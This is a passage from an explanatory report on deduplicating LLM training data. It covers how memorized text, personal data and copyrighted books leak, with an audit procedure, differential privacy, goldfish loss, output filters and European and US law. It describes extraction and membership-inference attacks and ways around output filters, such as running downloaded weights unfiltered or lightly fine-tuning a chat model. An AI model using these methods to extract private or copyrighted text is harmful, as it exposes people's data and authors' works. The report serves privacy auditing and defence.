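Deduplicating the Pile removed 38% of its tokens with almost no benefit. This may be partly because the Pythia team removed only whole documents, which leaves repeated passages in place. That can't be the full explanation, because removing near-duplicate documents from C4 also reduced copying sixfold or more, even though it removed only about 3% of the documents.

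The kind of repetition removed probably matters more than the amount. The rate at which a model reproduces a text unprompted rises much faster than the number of copies in the training data, so a few texts with thousands of copies can account for most of what the model reproduces. Removing C4's largest clusters of near-duplicate pages could sharply reduce this copying even if the pipeline missed many smaller clusters. The Pile's makers deliberately included some sources several times, which accounts for part of its duplication. Removing those extra copies shrinks the corpus a lot, but it doesn't remove a licence that appears in thousands of different code files.

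Results for the standard Pythia 2.8B fit this explanation. Maricato measured how much of a document's continuation the model recovered. For GitHub code, the average was 71% for training documents and 27% for unseen ones. For Wikipedia, the two averages differed by only about one percentage point. Testing the explanation directly would require counting the copies left in each deduplicated corpus and comparing the counts with what the models produced, and no study in the table did this.

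The training budget also differs. Lee and colleagues trained each model for about two epochs, so the deduplicated models processed fewer tokens. The Pythia team kept the number of tokens the same, so the deduplicated models repeated more of their data. The C4 results suggest that extra passes reduce the benefit of deduplication. But extra passes don't explain why Pythia showed almost no benefit, since the deduplicated C4 models still copied far less after two epochs.

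Deduplication also appears most effective when the test counts what the pipeline removed. The most successful C4 model was trained on data with no exact repeats of 50 tokens or more, and the unprompted tests counted exact matches of at least that length. A test that counts matches of 32 tokens or more can also detect repeated strings of 32 to 49 tokens, which that pipeline leaves in. An email address is shorter still and can appear in many documents that have little else in common.

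Comparing the same two models can give very different results with and without a prompt. Removing repeated strings from C4 reduced the amount of training text in unprompted samples by a factor of 21, but reduced prompted extraction by only a factor of three, even for texts with fewer than 35 copies. A prompt from the training data makes the rest of a text much easier to extract.

Results from different studies are hard to compare because the measured rate of copying depends heavily on the test. Lee and colleagues found that more than 5% of GPT-Neo 1.3B's output consisted of copied 50-token strings. Nasr and colleagues used different prompts and excluded repetitive text such as lists of numbers, and found 0.16% for the same model. An auditor should therefore compare two models within one study rather than compare a new model with a published percentage.

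Membership tests measure whether a document was in the training data. If deduplication leaves one copy, a test sensitive enough to detect one exposure should produce the same result before and after. An AUC of 0.99 also leaves almost no room to show an increase. Some of the score may not come from the model. On a set of Pile documents similar to the one used for the *AttenMIA* results, Maricato reached an AUC of 0.65 with a classifier that used only the words in the documents.

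Another measure, counterfactual memorization, could make deduplication look harmful. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of a dataset. They scored each document by how much better models predicted it when it was in their training data than when it was not. Documents with many near-duplicates generally scored low, because a model without one copy could learn the text from another. Removing the other copies could therefore raise the remaining document's score, even if the text became harder to extract.

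### An audit procedure

A developer can avoid most of these problems by planting canaries and deciding in advance what to compare. The full audit has six steps:

1. Choose the leakage tests and write down what result would count as success, such as halving the extraction of texts with ten or more copies without increasing it for texts with one.
2. Plant canaries in the raw data at known copy counts, before any text extraction or deduplication.
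3. Run the deduplication pipeline and count the copies that remain, for both the canaries and a sample of real texts.
4. Train one model on the original data and one on the deduplicated data, changing nothing else.
5. Run the same extraction tests on both models, with unseen texts as controls.
6. Report the results separately for each original copy count, including texts that appeared only once.

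**Planting canaries.** Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) provide a useful template in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They planted 800 email addresses and telephone numbers in fine-tuning data, each appearing 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times, and held out 1,000 others as controls. They checked that the planted and control items were similar in length and in their mix of addresses and numbers. They chose the final version of each model by its performance on ordinary tasks, so that the leakage results could not influence the choice.

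A deduplication audit needs several kinds of copy. Some canaries should be whole documents, some should be passages inside otherwise different documents, and some should have a few tokens changed in each copy. For format-shifted copies, the developer should add real scans, PDFs and subtitle files to the raw data, so that the pipeline's own extraction tools produce the errors. The developer should assign canaries to these groups at random, as in the Hubble experiment.

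Planting texts is also practical for large models. *Apertus* (2025), which trained models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, planted passages from Project Gutenberg books at set frequencies during pretraining. Recall stayed at the baseline at every frequency, but the training also skipped some tokens to keep the models from learning long passages in full. When a developer combines such a method with deduplication, the audit can separate the two effects only if the comparison model also uses the method.

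After deduplication, the auditor should count the remaining copies, including deliberate repeats and extra epochs. Noor and colleagues trained for three epochs, so even a canary with a single copy appeared three times in training. The auditor should also count copies of real texts, because canaries can't show how many copies of a particular licence or news story the corpus contains. For example, Eichin and colleagues were able to select memorized texts whose 32-token continuations still appeared more than five times in the deduplicated Pile. For a small sample of texts, the auditor should search for altered copies too.

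Ideally, the developer would train two deduplicated models, one for as many epochs as the original model and one on as many tokens. The second would make more passes over the data because deduplication shrinks the dataset, so comparing the two would show how much of the benefit the extra passes cancel. The developer should also train each version several times with different random seeds, as Noor and colleagues did with three seeds.

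This is too expensive for a large model, and a small model shows only part of what a large one would memorize. Biderman and colleagues found that 93% of the sequences memorized by Pythia 1.4B were also memorized by the 12-billion-parameter version, but the smaller model had memorized only 55% of what the larger one did. Stopping the large model's training early has the same problem. After about a sixth of its training, Pythia 12B had memorized only half of the sequences seen early in training that it would have memorized by the end.

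To test for leaked passages, the auditor can start with the standard 50-token extraction test that Cooper and colleagues describe, then add the probabilistic and near-verbatim versions. Each model needs its own threshold, set using the unseen controls, because deduplication can change how well a model predicts ordinary text. The tests should run without output filters, which could block exact matches even though the model still stores the text.

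Short strings such as email addresses need the check that Maricato used, which tests whether the model also produces the string when prompted with unrelated text. Without it, Pythia 2.8B appeared to leak 17.2% of the documents instead of 12.8%, so about a quarter of the apparent leaks were strings that the model also produced after unrelated prompts.

Unprompted samples show what an attacker without the training data could find. The auditor should generate the same number of tokens from the models trained with and without deduplication, then check both outputs for text copied from the training set as it was before deduplication. They should also report both the share of output that is copied and the number of distinct texts copied, because a model that constantly repeats one licence can have a high share but reveal very little.

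For each copy count, the auditor should report how many texts leaked from both models, only the original model, and only the deduplicated one, because a total can hide new leaks. Some differences will be due to chance, so the auditor should also run the sampling twice on the same model and count the texts that leak in only one run.

### Results that would show failure

The table shows what to look for in each group of canaries. For the single-copy group, "more often" means more than chance would explain.

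| Canaries | Copies that should remain | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50 identical documents | 1 | Several copies remain, or the text leaks more often than single-copy canaries |
| 50 identical passages in different documents | 1 if the pipeline searches for repeated strings | The passage leaks about as often as before |
| 50 copies with a few tokens changed | Few, if the pipeline should catch altered copies | Most copies remain and the original wording leaks |
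| 50 scans, PDFs or transcripts | Few, if the pipeline should catch other formats | Most copies remain and the original wording leaks |
| 1 copy | 1 | The deduplicated model leaks it more often than the original model |
| Never planted | 0 | The test labels more of them as memorized than the chosen false-positive rate allows |

If leakage from the deduplicated model still increases with the number of copies in the original data, that is the clearest sign of failure. If the pipeline had reduced every canary to one copy, those with 50 original copies should leak no more often than those with one. The prompted tests by Lee and colleagues and by Carlini and colleagues both found such an increase in models trained on deduplicated C4. But those tests used real texts, and the most repeated ones may have been easier to predict. Randomly choosing how many copies each canary gets rules out that explanation.

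A low leakage rate in both models doesn't show that deduplication worked. If the original model doesn't leak canaries with 50 copies, the test may be too weak to detect any benefit, and the auditor needs more copies or a stronger test. The number of copies needed depends on the model. In the experiments by Noor and colleagues, ten copies made at least half of the canaries extractable from two of the models, a third model needed 50 copies, and a fourth never reached that level.

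The audit also needs enough canaries. If none of 200 single-copy canaries leaks, the true leak rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000 canaries, again with no leaks.

If single-copy canaries leak more often after deduplication, comparing the two deduplicated models can help identify the cause. An increase only in the model with the larger token budget suggests that the extra passes over the data caused it. The developer could then add new data or train for less time without changing the deduplication pipeline.

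## Personal data and records that appear only once

A language model can do harm by leaking a password or medical record that occurs only once in its training data. Deduplication can't prevent this because there is no second copy to remove. In "Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better", Lee and colleagues warn that deduplication is not enough to protect bank passwords and medical records, and that developers should never train on such data.

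The average risk to a record that appears only once is low. In the Hubble experiment, membership inference on biographies with one copy was only slightly better than guessing. But a web corpus contains details about many people. If a model leaked one in every 10,000 of 100 million single-copy records, it would expose 10,000 records.

### Contact details in otherwise different documents

Deduplication can miss repeated personal data. Suppose someone sends 300 emails of 200 words, each ending in the same 15-word signature with a name and phone number. If two of these emails have nothing else in common, they share 11 of 381 distinct five-word shingles, a Jaccard similarity of 0.03. No near-duplicate search would match them. A search for repeated 50-token strings would probably also miss the signature because it is too short. The model would then train on the same name and number 300 times.

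This may be one reason Maricato found that the deduplicated version of Pythia 2.8B leaked email addresses and phone numbers about as often as the standard version. Even a perfect search for duplicates would leave one copy of the number. The number may already be public, but Lee and colleagues point out that a model can violate someone's expectations of privacy by repeating public information in a surprising context.

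### Recovering details from a biography

Wei and colleagues inserted biographies of invented people into the Hubble training data to study leaks of personal details. The biographies followed a template with a birthplace, a university, an occupation, an email address and a random ID code. The researchers tried to recover one detail at a time. They either had the model complete a sentence or compared the probabilities it assigned to each of 10 possible answers (15 for email addresses).

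Accuracy depended heavily on what the attacker already knew. For the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, 16 copies were enough for nearly 100% accuracy when the prompt contained the rest of the biography, but accuracy was much lower when it contained only the name. A former employer who knows most of a person's history could learn more from the model than a stranger.

The type of data also made a difference, even within the same biography.

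| Detail | Result |
|---|---|
| Occupation | Given the name and nationality, the models chose correctly less than half the time, even with many copies. They chose most other details almost perfectly. |
| Email address | The models could reproduce it with high accuracy from every type of prompt, although it came late in the biography. |
| ID code | The models could reproduce it when the prompt contained all the preceding text, but not from the name alone. |

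Test results for one type of data are therefore weak evidence about another. Some correct answers may also have been guesses, since Hubble models not trained on the biographies could sometimes infer a person's nationality from their name.

Models can also reveal facts that the training data never states directly. Wei and colleagues added chats by users with random usernames to the training data, each written to reflect a short personal description that was left out. Given a username, the models did little better than chance at choosing the right description from 10 options. When matching a description to a username, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens was right up to 34% of the time for chats with 64 copies, compared with 10% for guessing.

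### Biographies in different words

Wei and colleagues trained two more models on paraphrased biographies to find out whether facts leak without repeated wording. A biography that would have had 64 exact copies instead had 64 different paraphrases. When the attacker knew everything except one detail, the 8-billion-parameter model chose the right answer 89% of the time, compared with 100% for a model trained on exact copies.

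When the attacker knew only the name, the model trained on many paraphrases did better than the one trained on the same number of exact copies. The researchers suggest that varied wording teaches a model the facts in a form it can use in new contexts, while exact copies mainly teach it a fixed text. The result depended on model size and the type of test, and the 1-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases could not produce the details in its own output.

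Shilov and colleagues had earlier found that paraphrases added relatively little to verbatim memorization. The Hubble result is compatible with this, because a model can learn someone's birthplace without learning any particular sentence about it. The Hubble paraphrases also kept every detail in its original form, so the same email address still appeared next to the same name many times in the training data. An audit that looks only for 50-token passages would miss this kind of leak.

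### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a trained model. It applies to a training procedure with some randomness in it, and compares the models that the procedure could produce with and without the record. For any possible result, such as the model revealing a certain phone number, the guarantee is:

P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without the record) + δ

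The same limit applies when the two cases are swapped. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a very small allowance for exceptions. With ε = 2, including the record can make a result at most e² (about 7.4) times as likely, apart from that allowance.

The usual method computes a separate parameter update for each training example in a batch and shrinks any update that exceeds a fixed size. It then combines the updates and adds random noise. One example can therefore shift the parameters only slightly, and the noise hides a shift of that size.

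A differential privacy guarantee weakens quickly when a record is duplicated. If the guarantee is ε for one record, it becomes kε for k copies, or 10ε for ten. Removing one copy can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e^ε, so removing all k copies one at a time can change it by a factor of up to e^(kε).

Someone guessing a random four-digit code would be right one time in 10,000 if the code was not in the model's training data. The table shows the most that the model could raise this chance with ε = 2, ignoring δ.

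| Copies | Total ε | Largest factor | Highest chance of guessing the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 | 0.07% |
| 2 | 4 | 55 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 6 | 403 | 4% |
| 4 | 8 | 2,981 | 30% |
| 5 | 10 | 22,026 | No limit |
| 10 | 20 | about 5 × 10⁸ | No limit |

With five or more copies, the differential privacy guarantee no longer rules out the model revealing the code every time. This is a worst case, and actual leakage may be much lower, but the purpose of differential privacy is to set a limit that holds even against attacks nobody has tried.

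A developer needs to deduplicate the training data before relying on a differential privacy guarantee. Otherwise, a figure such as ε = 2 describes the protection for one copy of a record, not for a person whose record appears ten times. The developer could instead set ε to 0.2 for each copy, so that ten copies add up to 2, but this requires more noise and produces a weaker model.

Deduplication can't replace differential privacy, because it doesn't limit what the model learns from the remaining copy. It also can't guarantee that only one copy remains. For example, a phone number in 300 signatures would still count as 300 records. A developer could apply differential privacy's guarantee to all of a person's records as a group, but would first have to know which documents mention that person, which is rarely possible with web text.

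### What VaultGemma protects

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter model that Google researchers trained with differential privacy from the start. They used the same data as for Gemma 2, an earlier Google model trained without this protection. Some developers apply differential privacy only during fine-tuning, but the paper warns that this leaves the original training data exposed and can create a false sense of security.

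The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 760 English words. It covers every use of a sequence in training, so extra passes over the data don't weaken it. Duplicates in the data do weaken the protection, because each copy counts as a separate sequence. The team deliberately repeated some documents up to seven times to give them more weight, although for most sources the number was below three.

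For a text with seven copies, the total ε is 14, the factor rises from 7.4 to about 1.2 million, and δ grows to about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Any copies already in the source data would raise these values further. The software also splits long documents, so several sequences from one patient's file could mention the same diagnosis.

The VaultGemma team then ran the standard 50-token extraction test on about a million samples of training data and found no matches, even when they allowed differences of up to 10%. The same kind of test detected memorization in every Gemma model trained without differential privacy. If the samples had been chosen at random, finding no matches in a million would put the extraction rate below about three in a million, at 95% confidence. The team didn't test for short strings such as phone numbers or report results by number of copies.

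This protection substantially reduces performance. VaultGemma answered 11.2% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B. The team compares VaultGemma's overall performance with that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found that, on scientific topics, an average of 39.5% of the factual claims in VaultGemma's writing were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. The two models also differ in other ways, so differential privacy may not account for the whole gap. Some loss is expected, though, because limiting what a model learns from one record also makes it harder to learn a fact that few documents mention.

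### Scrubbing personal data

Scrubbing means searching the training data for personal details and deleting them or replacing them with placeholders. It can remove data that occurs only once. A rule that recognizes the format of email addresses will find an address whether it appears in one document or 300, regardless of the surrounding text. But scrubbing can miss details without a recognizable format, such as a password that looks like any other word or a diagnosis in an ordinary sentence. Some models, such as those for healthcare, may also need personal data for their task.

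Removing some people's data can also expose other people's. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues showed this with image classifiers in *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022). They trained 200,000 small models on random halves of a set of 50,000 images and measured how reliably a membership test worked on each image. They then removed the 5,000 most exposed images and trained new models on the rest.

Before the removal, the test detected 1.5% of training images at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. It detected only 0.1% of the 45,000 images that would remain, so removing the most exposed images should have reduced leakage by a factor of 15. When the researchers retrained the models without those images, the test detected 0.6% of the remaining images. Some images that had been safe were now easy to detect. Removing 5,000 random images had no such effect, so the smaller dataset was not the cause.

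This is probably because adding an unusual image changes a model very little when the training data already includes several like it. Without the others, the image is easier to detect. In one case, removing 10 chosen images raised the membership test's accuracy on another image from 66% to 81%.

The researchers also removed 5,275 duplicate images and found that the effect persisted. Deduplication made some images much easier to detect. Before it, one copy of an image could be in the training data while the other was not, which made it harder to tell whether a particular copy had been included. But if a person's copies are always all included or all excluded, as they would be if the person asked the developer to delete them, extra copies make the person easier to detect.

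### Side effects in language models

Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training*, found similar effects with email addresses. They inserted addresses from the Enron collection into Wikipedia text, each exactly once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the result. When they gave the model 25,000 short prompts from Common Crawl, it produced some of the addresses, even though the prompts had no particular connection to them.

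The researchers deleted every address they had extracted from the training data, fine-tuned the original model again and repeated the same prompts. The new model produced addresses that the previous one had not. The prompts produced no more addresses after four rounds of deletion and retraining. Deleting a random 10% of the addresses also exposed new ones. Retraining without deleting anything changed the results less, so chance differences between training runs don't explain the effect. The newly exposed addresses already had a high probability under the first model, which suggests they were close to extractable from the beginning.

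With sampling, the researchers extracted 57 addresses from a model trained on half of the collection and 283 from a model trained on all of it. Part of the increase came from addresses that both models had seen. Addresses in the first tenth of the collection became up to about 7.5 times as easy to extract when the training data also included the other nine tenths. Adding new users' data can therefore increase the risk to existing users.

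**Training on similar names.** As many as a third of the extracted addresses became extractable only after the model had trained on other data for a while. The trigger was usually text containing the same names. When the researchers removed such text and repeated that part of the training, all but 10 of the 177 affected addresses were no longer extractable. The effect resembles the latent memorization that Duan and colleagues reported, but here the researchers identified a specific cause.

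These results come from fine-tuning on a small dataset with many email addresses. Since the effect of one copy depends on the size of the corpus, a single address in a web-scale corpus should be much less exposed. Borkar and colleagues also tested only email addresses, and the results may differ for other kinds of personal data.

The results show why a developer shouldn't remove only the records that an audit extracted. Removing every record of that type is safer, but a filter that misses 5% of them may leave the missed records more exposed than before. The developer therefore has to retrain the model and test the remaining records again. The same applies after deduplication, which also changes the data around each record.

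### When a model counts as anonymous in Europe

The GDPR, Europe's data protection law, does not apply to anonymous information, so a developer who can show that a model is anonymous does not have to treat the model itself as personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to keep national authorities consistent in applying the GDPR, explains what a claim of anonymity requires in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024).

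The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) says that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that authorities should judge each case separately. A model counts as anonymous only if, for any person whose data the developer used for training, the likelihood of extracting personal data directly from the model is "insignificant", and so is the likelihood of obtaining it through prompts, deliberately or by accident. The authority must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

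Because this standard applies to every person, a low average extraction rate is not enough. A model could leak almost nothing on average and still reveal one patient's record. The EDPB lists the uniqueness of records in the training data among the factors to consider, so an audit should report results for single-copy records separately. The authority should also consider what someone with direct access to the model could extract, which an output filter would not prevent. It may expect more testing of a public model than of one that only a company's employees can use.

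Deduplication could form part of the evidence, but no single measure settles the matter. The EDPB asks authorities to examine:

- how the developer chose data sources and limited or filtered personal data
- whether training used effective privacy techniques, such as differential privacy
- how the model performed in tests of membership inference, regurgitation and other known attacks
- what the developer documented, including who ran the tests, when and how

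Passing these tests is evidence only that the model resists the attacks tested. If the authority can't confirm from the documentation that the measures worked, it can conclude that the developer has failed to meet its obligations. A model that isn't anonymous can still be lawful, but the developer needs a legal basis for processing the personal data and must respect people's rights over it.

The EDPB has since drafted more general guidance, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). It adopted the draft on 7 July 2026 for public consultation until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). At the same meeting, it adopted guidelines on web scraping for generative AI, according to *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026) from the Maltese data protection authority (IDPC).

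Once final, the EDPB's draft anonymisation guidelines will replace a 2014 opinion that the EDPB still relied on in its 2024 opinion on AI models. According to the law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the main change is that the draft follows a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice and treats anonymity as relative, so the same dataset can be personal data for one organization and anonymous for another. If authorities apply this to models, whether a model is anonymous for an organization could depend on whether the organization has the model's parameters or can only send it prompts, and on what else the organization knows about the people in the training data.

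## Copyrighted books, lyrics and news articles

A web corpus can contain a famous novel as whole editions, chapters on fan sites, and passages in reviews, school handouts, lists of quotations and forum posts. Deduplication can't reduce these to one copy because most of the documents share only the words they took from the novel.

### Why copies of a famous work survive

A 1,000-word review that quotes 60 consecutive words from a novel contains only a tiny fraction of the book's shingles, so no near-duplicate search will match the two. A search for repeated 50-token strings can find the quotation, which is about 80 tokens long, but only if the wording is identical and both documents are in the same shard. It would miss a 30-word quotation.

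Some parts of a book can also have many more copies in training data than others. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (Nik Khah, 2026) counted exact copies of sentences in the public training data of two model families, OLMo 2 and Pythia. In the OLMo 2 data, sentences from the middle of six classic novels typically had tens of copies, while 12 famous lines had a median of 1,192 copies.

An exact search misses many copies because of small differences in formatting. When Nik Khah lengthened passages word by word, the number of exact matches stayed the same up to 40 words for most passages, but for some it fell by a factor of ten or more after about 25 words. A 140-word paragraph typically had no exact match at all, although both corpora contain many copies of these novels. A pipeline that hashes whole paragraphs would therefore treat many editions as different texts.

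Song lyrics and news articles also spread through reposts and quotations, but they are much shorter than books. A 50-token passage is a tiny part of a novel but can be a whole verse of a song, so the short fragments that string searches leave behind matter more for lyrics.

### How much of a book a model can reproduce

A copyright claim concerns a particular work, so an average extraction rate is of little use to a court. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Conference on Language Modeling, 2026), Cooper and colleagues measured memorization book by book. They tested 14 models with downloadable parameters on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers have used for training. They picked half of the books at random and chose the rest to include bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors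 who were suing Meta.

For each book, they tested a 100-token passage starting at every tenth character, which gave about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. Using probabilistic extraction, they counted a passage as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of producing its last 50 tokens exactly. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall within at least one extracted 50-token ending. The table gives the coverage of six books for five models of similar size.

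| Book | Llama 1 65B | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek v1 67B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Great Gatsby* | 73.6% | 71.8% | 88.8% | 23.7% | 26.9% |
| *Ulysses* | 1.6% | 10.1% | 76.1% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| *The Hobbit* | 19.8% | 15.0% | 68.7% | 2.3% | 10.6% |
| *The Alchemist* | 11.9% | 10.8% | 49.1% | 3.9% | 5.8% |
| *Twilight* | 2.3% | 1.7% | 5.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

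Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of randomly chosen Books3 passages but 96% of the first Harry Potter book. It had memorized less than 2% of most of the 200 books tested. Much of what models reproduced from such books was copyright notices, publishers' addresses and author biographies, which also appear in many other places.

Coverage also varied between books by the same author. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of three books by Ta-Nehisi Coates, one of the authors suing Meta, was 14.3%, 0.9% and 0%.

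These figures are minimums, because longer prompts extract more text. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. False positives are unlikely to explain the results. In four books published after the Llama models' training, the only passages above the threshold were copyright notices and popular quotations.

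The coverage test takes each prompt from the book itself, so high coverage doesn't mean that someone could extract the whole book in one go. Cooper and colleagues did generate a nearly complete copy of the first Harry Potter book from Llama 3.1 70B, giving the model only the opening words and then its own output. The copy scored 0.992 on a word-by-word comparison where 1 is a perfect match. The same procedure reproduced the first two-thirds of an essay by Coates, about 10,000 words, but for *Sandman Slim* the model generated a different story. In *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) generated a close copy of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* from Llama 3 70B. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) also obtained near-verbatim text of books from commercial systems.

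In the Harry Potter output, a line about a borrowed motorcycle differs from the Books3 copy but matches editions printed before 2004, when the publisher changed the line to fit the plot of later books. The model must have learned the older wording from another source, such as an earlier edition or a fan site.

### Does the number of copies explain it?

The most memorized books tend to be popular ones, which probably also have the most copies online. The Hubble experiment can separate the effects of popularity and copy count because Wei and colleagues assigned copy counts at random. They inserted passages from popular and unpopular Project Gutenberg books into the training data, using downloads to measure popularity. They expected the models to memorize the popular books better, since other documents are more likely to discuss them.

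With the same number of copies, the 1-billion-parameter models memorized popular and less popular books about equally well, and the 8-billion-parameter models memorized the popular ones only slightly better. Repetition therefore seems to affect memorization much more than popularity does, though the gap could be wider in a model with 70 billion parameters.

Evidence from existing models is harder to interpret. Ma and colleagues tested 32 Project Gutenberg books and found a correlation of 0.5 between a book's number of Goodreads ratings and how closely a version of Llama 3.1 70B reproduced its text. They suggest that popular books have more copies in the training data, but they didn't count the copies. Some of the books with few ratings may not have been in the data at all, which would produce a correlation even if extra copies made no difference.

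Nik Khah did count copies and found a much weaker effect. The test used only OLMo 2 1B's loss to distinguish training sentences from unseen ones. Its AUC was 0.66 for sentences with 1 to 9 copies, 0.59 for 10 to 99 and 0.57 for 100 to 999. The AUC rose to 0.83 for the famous lines, but this figure is uncertain because there were only 12 of them. Nik Khah concludes that exposure leaves a strong trace only in sentences that are also famous, so the test can't separate the effect of exposure from that of fame.

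This seems to contradict the Hubble results, in which 64 copies made nearly every inserted text detectable. One reason may be that most of Nik Khah's unseen sentences were real sentences from the novels with one word changed. A model that memorized the originals would also predict these fuzzy duplicates better, which would lower the AUC.

A second test avoids this problem by giving the same sentence to an OLMo 2 model and a Pythia model, whose training data contained different numbers of copies of it. Within each book, copy counts explained less than 1% of the variation in the difference between the two models' losses. But the counts leave out reformatted copies, and the sentences were only 10 to 16 words long. A small difference in loss also doesn't show how much harder it is to extract a long passage.

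The number of copies of each book in the training data may explain why a model memorizes some books better than others, but it doesn't fully explain differences between models. Pythia 12B and Llama 1 13B are similar in size and were both trained on Books3, yet coverage of *The Great Gatsby* was 1.5% for Pythia and 14.3% for Llama. Cooper and colleagues doubt that a small number of duplicates can fully account for the memorization in Llama 3.1 70B. How often each model was trained on the same book data could also matter, but developers often don't disclose this.

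Researchers could help answer the question by running the book test on a model with searchable training data. They could then compare each book's coverage with the number of exact and altered copies of its passages in that data.

### Goldfish loss

A developer that can't remove every copy of a work can limit what the model learns from the remaining copies. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (2024) introduced the goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the training loss. The model still receives these tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. To reproduce the passage later, the model has to guess the skipped tokens, and a wrong guess can make the rest of its output diverge from the original.

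The software chooses which tokens to skip by computing a hash of the few tokens before each position, so it skips the same tokens in every exact copy of a passage. If it instead skipped one token in 50 at random, a model trained on two copies would learn from about 99.96% of the tokens. The hash also works across documents. When a review quotes a novel, the software skips the same tokens in the quotation as in the novel, except near the start of the quotation, where the preceding text is different.

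Altered copies make the method less effective. If the hash covers the previous 13 tokens, changing one token can change which of the next 13 the software skips. In a scan with an error every 20 tokens, this affects about two-thirds of positions, so the model can learn from the scan many of the tokens skipped in the clean copy. The more the editions differ, the fewer tokens are skipped in all of them.

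The protection also depends on the passage's length. The table shows a model's chance of producing a whole passage if it gives each memorized token a probability of 99% and each skipped token 50%.

| Tokens skipped in training | 50-token passage | 500-token passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 0.7% |
| One in 50 | 31% | 0.0007% |
| One in two | 0.000002% | Practically zero |

Skipping one token in 50 would therefore protect a chapter of a novel much better than the chorus of a song. Skipping half the tokens protects both, but then the model learns to predict only half of its training text.

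*Democratizing AI* (2025) continued training models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters on Wikipedia text while skipping about half the tokens. Exact recall fell to about the level for text not used in this training. It rose slightly in the 405-billion-parameter model, probably because that model had already memorized some of the skipped tokens during its original training.

*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) tested a goldfish loss that skipped only 2% of tokens. It measured how much of a 500-token continuation each model recovered in the right order, on a scale from 0 to 1. After training on a text 128 times, an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model scored above 0.95 for most texts, while the models trained with goldfish loss stayed below 0.4. The goldfish-loss models did about as well as ordinary models on general tests.

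*Apertus* used the method on a much larger scale, training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. It reports that the method suppressed word-for-word recall even of texts the model had seen 128 times. Some of this may be due to dilution, because 128 copies spread evenly over 15 trillion tokens would be only one copy per 117 billion tokens. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* provides stronger evidence because it includes a comparison with ordinary training. The results are also less informative about famous books, whose editions often differ slightly.

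The Apertus developers also removed pages from websites that had blocked AI crawlers by January 2025, even if the pages came from older crawls. This respects a publisher's choice about its own site but doesn't remove copies that other sites have posted.

### Output filters

An output filter compares a model's answer with a database of protected text and blocks any match. This works well against exact copies, but a filter that looks for 50-token matches would let through a whole chapter if at least one token in every 50 were different. *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito et al., 2023) found that models still output memorized text with slight changes when a filter blocked every exact match. Cooper and colleagues later found passages that a model would never reproduce exactly but would very probably reproduce with a few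 edits.

Looking for shorter matches catches more of these altered copies, but it also blocks common phrases and legitimate quotations. The database also has to cover different editions, because one built from the Books3 copy of Harry Potter would not contain the pre-2004 line that Llama 3.1 70B produced.

A filter leaves the memorized text in the model, and anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter. Training a model to act as a chatbot can also hide memorized text without removing it. Ma and colleagues could extract almost nothing from the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B, but after a little further training it again reproduced most of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*.

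### When memorized text counts as a copy

The German music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of songs such as "Atemlos" and "Männer" almost exactly on request. According to *Autocomplete*, an article on the German technology news site heise, a Munich court found that ChatGPT had memorized these lyrics and barred OpenAI from storing copyrighted texts. An English court reached the opposite conclusion about Stable Diffusion, an image model.

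US courts have not yet decided whether a model contains a copy of a work it has memorized, according to Lemley and Cooper. The courts have rejected a broader claim that a model is automatically a derivative work of everything it was trained on. Two have also ruled that training language models on copyrighted works was fair use, so the developers did not need permission. In one of these cases, against Meta, the court noted that neither side had shown that large amounts of the authors' books could be extracted.

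Lemley and Cooper expect courts to take a functional approach and find that a model contains a copy only if extracting the work is straightforward. They find this unsatisfying as policy but consider it the most likely outcome under current law. Lemley previously represented AI companies in some of these cases. If courts take this approach, deduplication could affect whether a model counts as containing a copy, because works with fewer copies in the training data are usually harder to extract.

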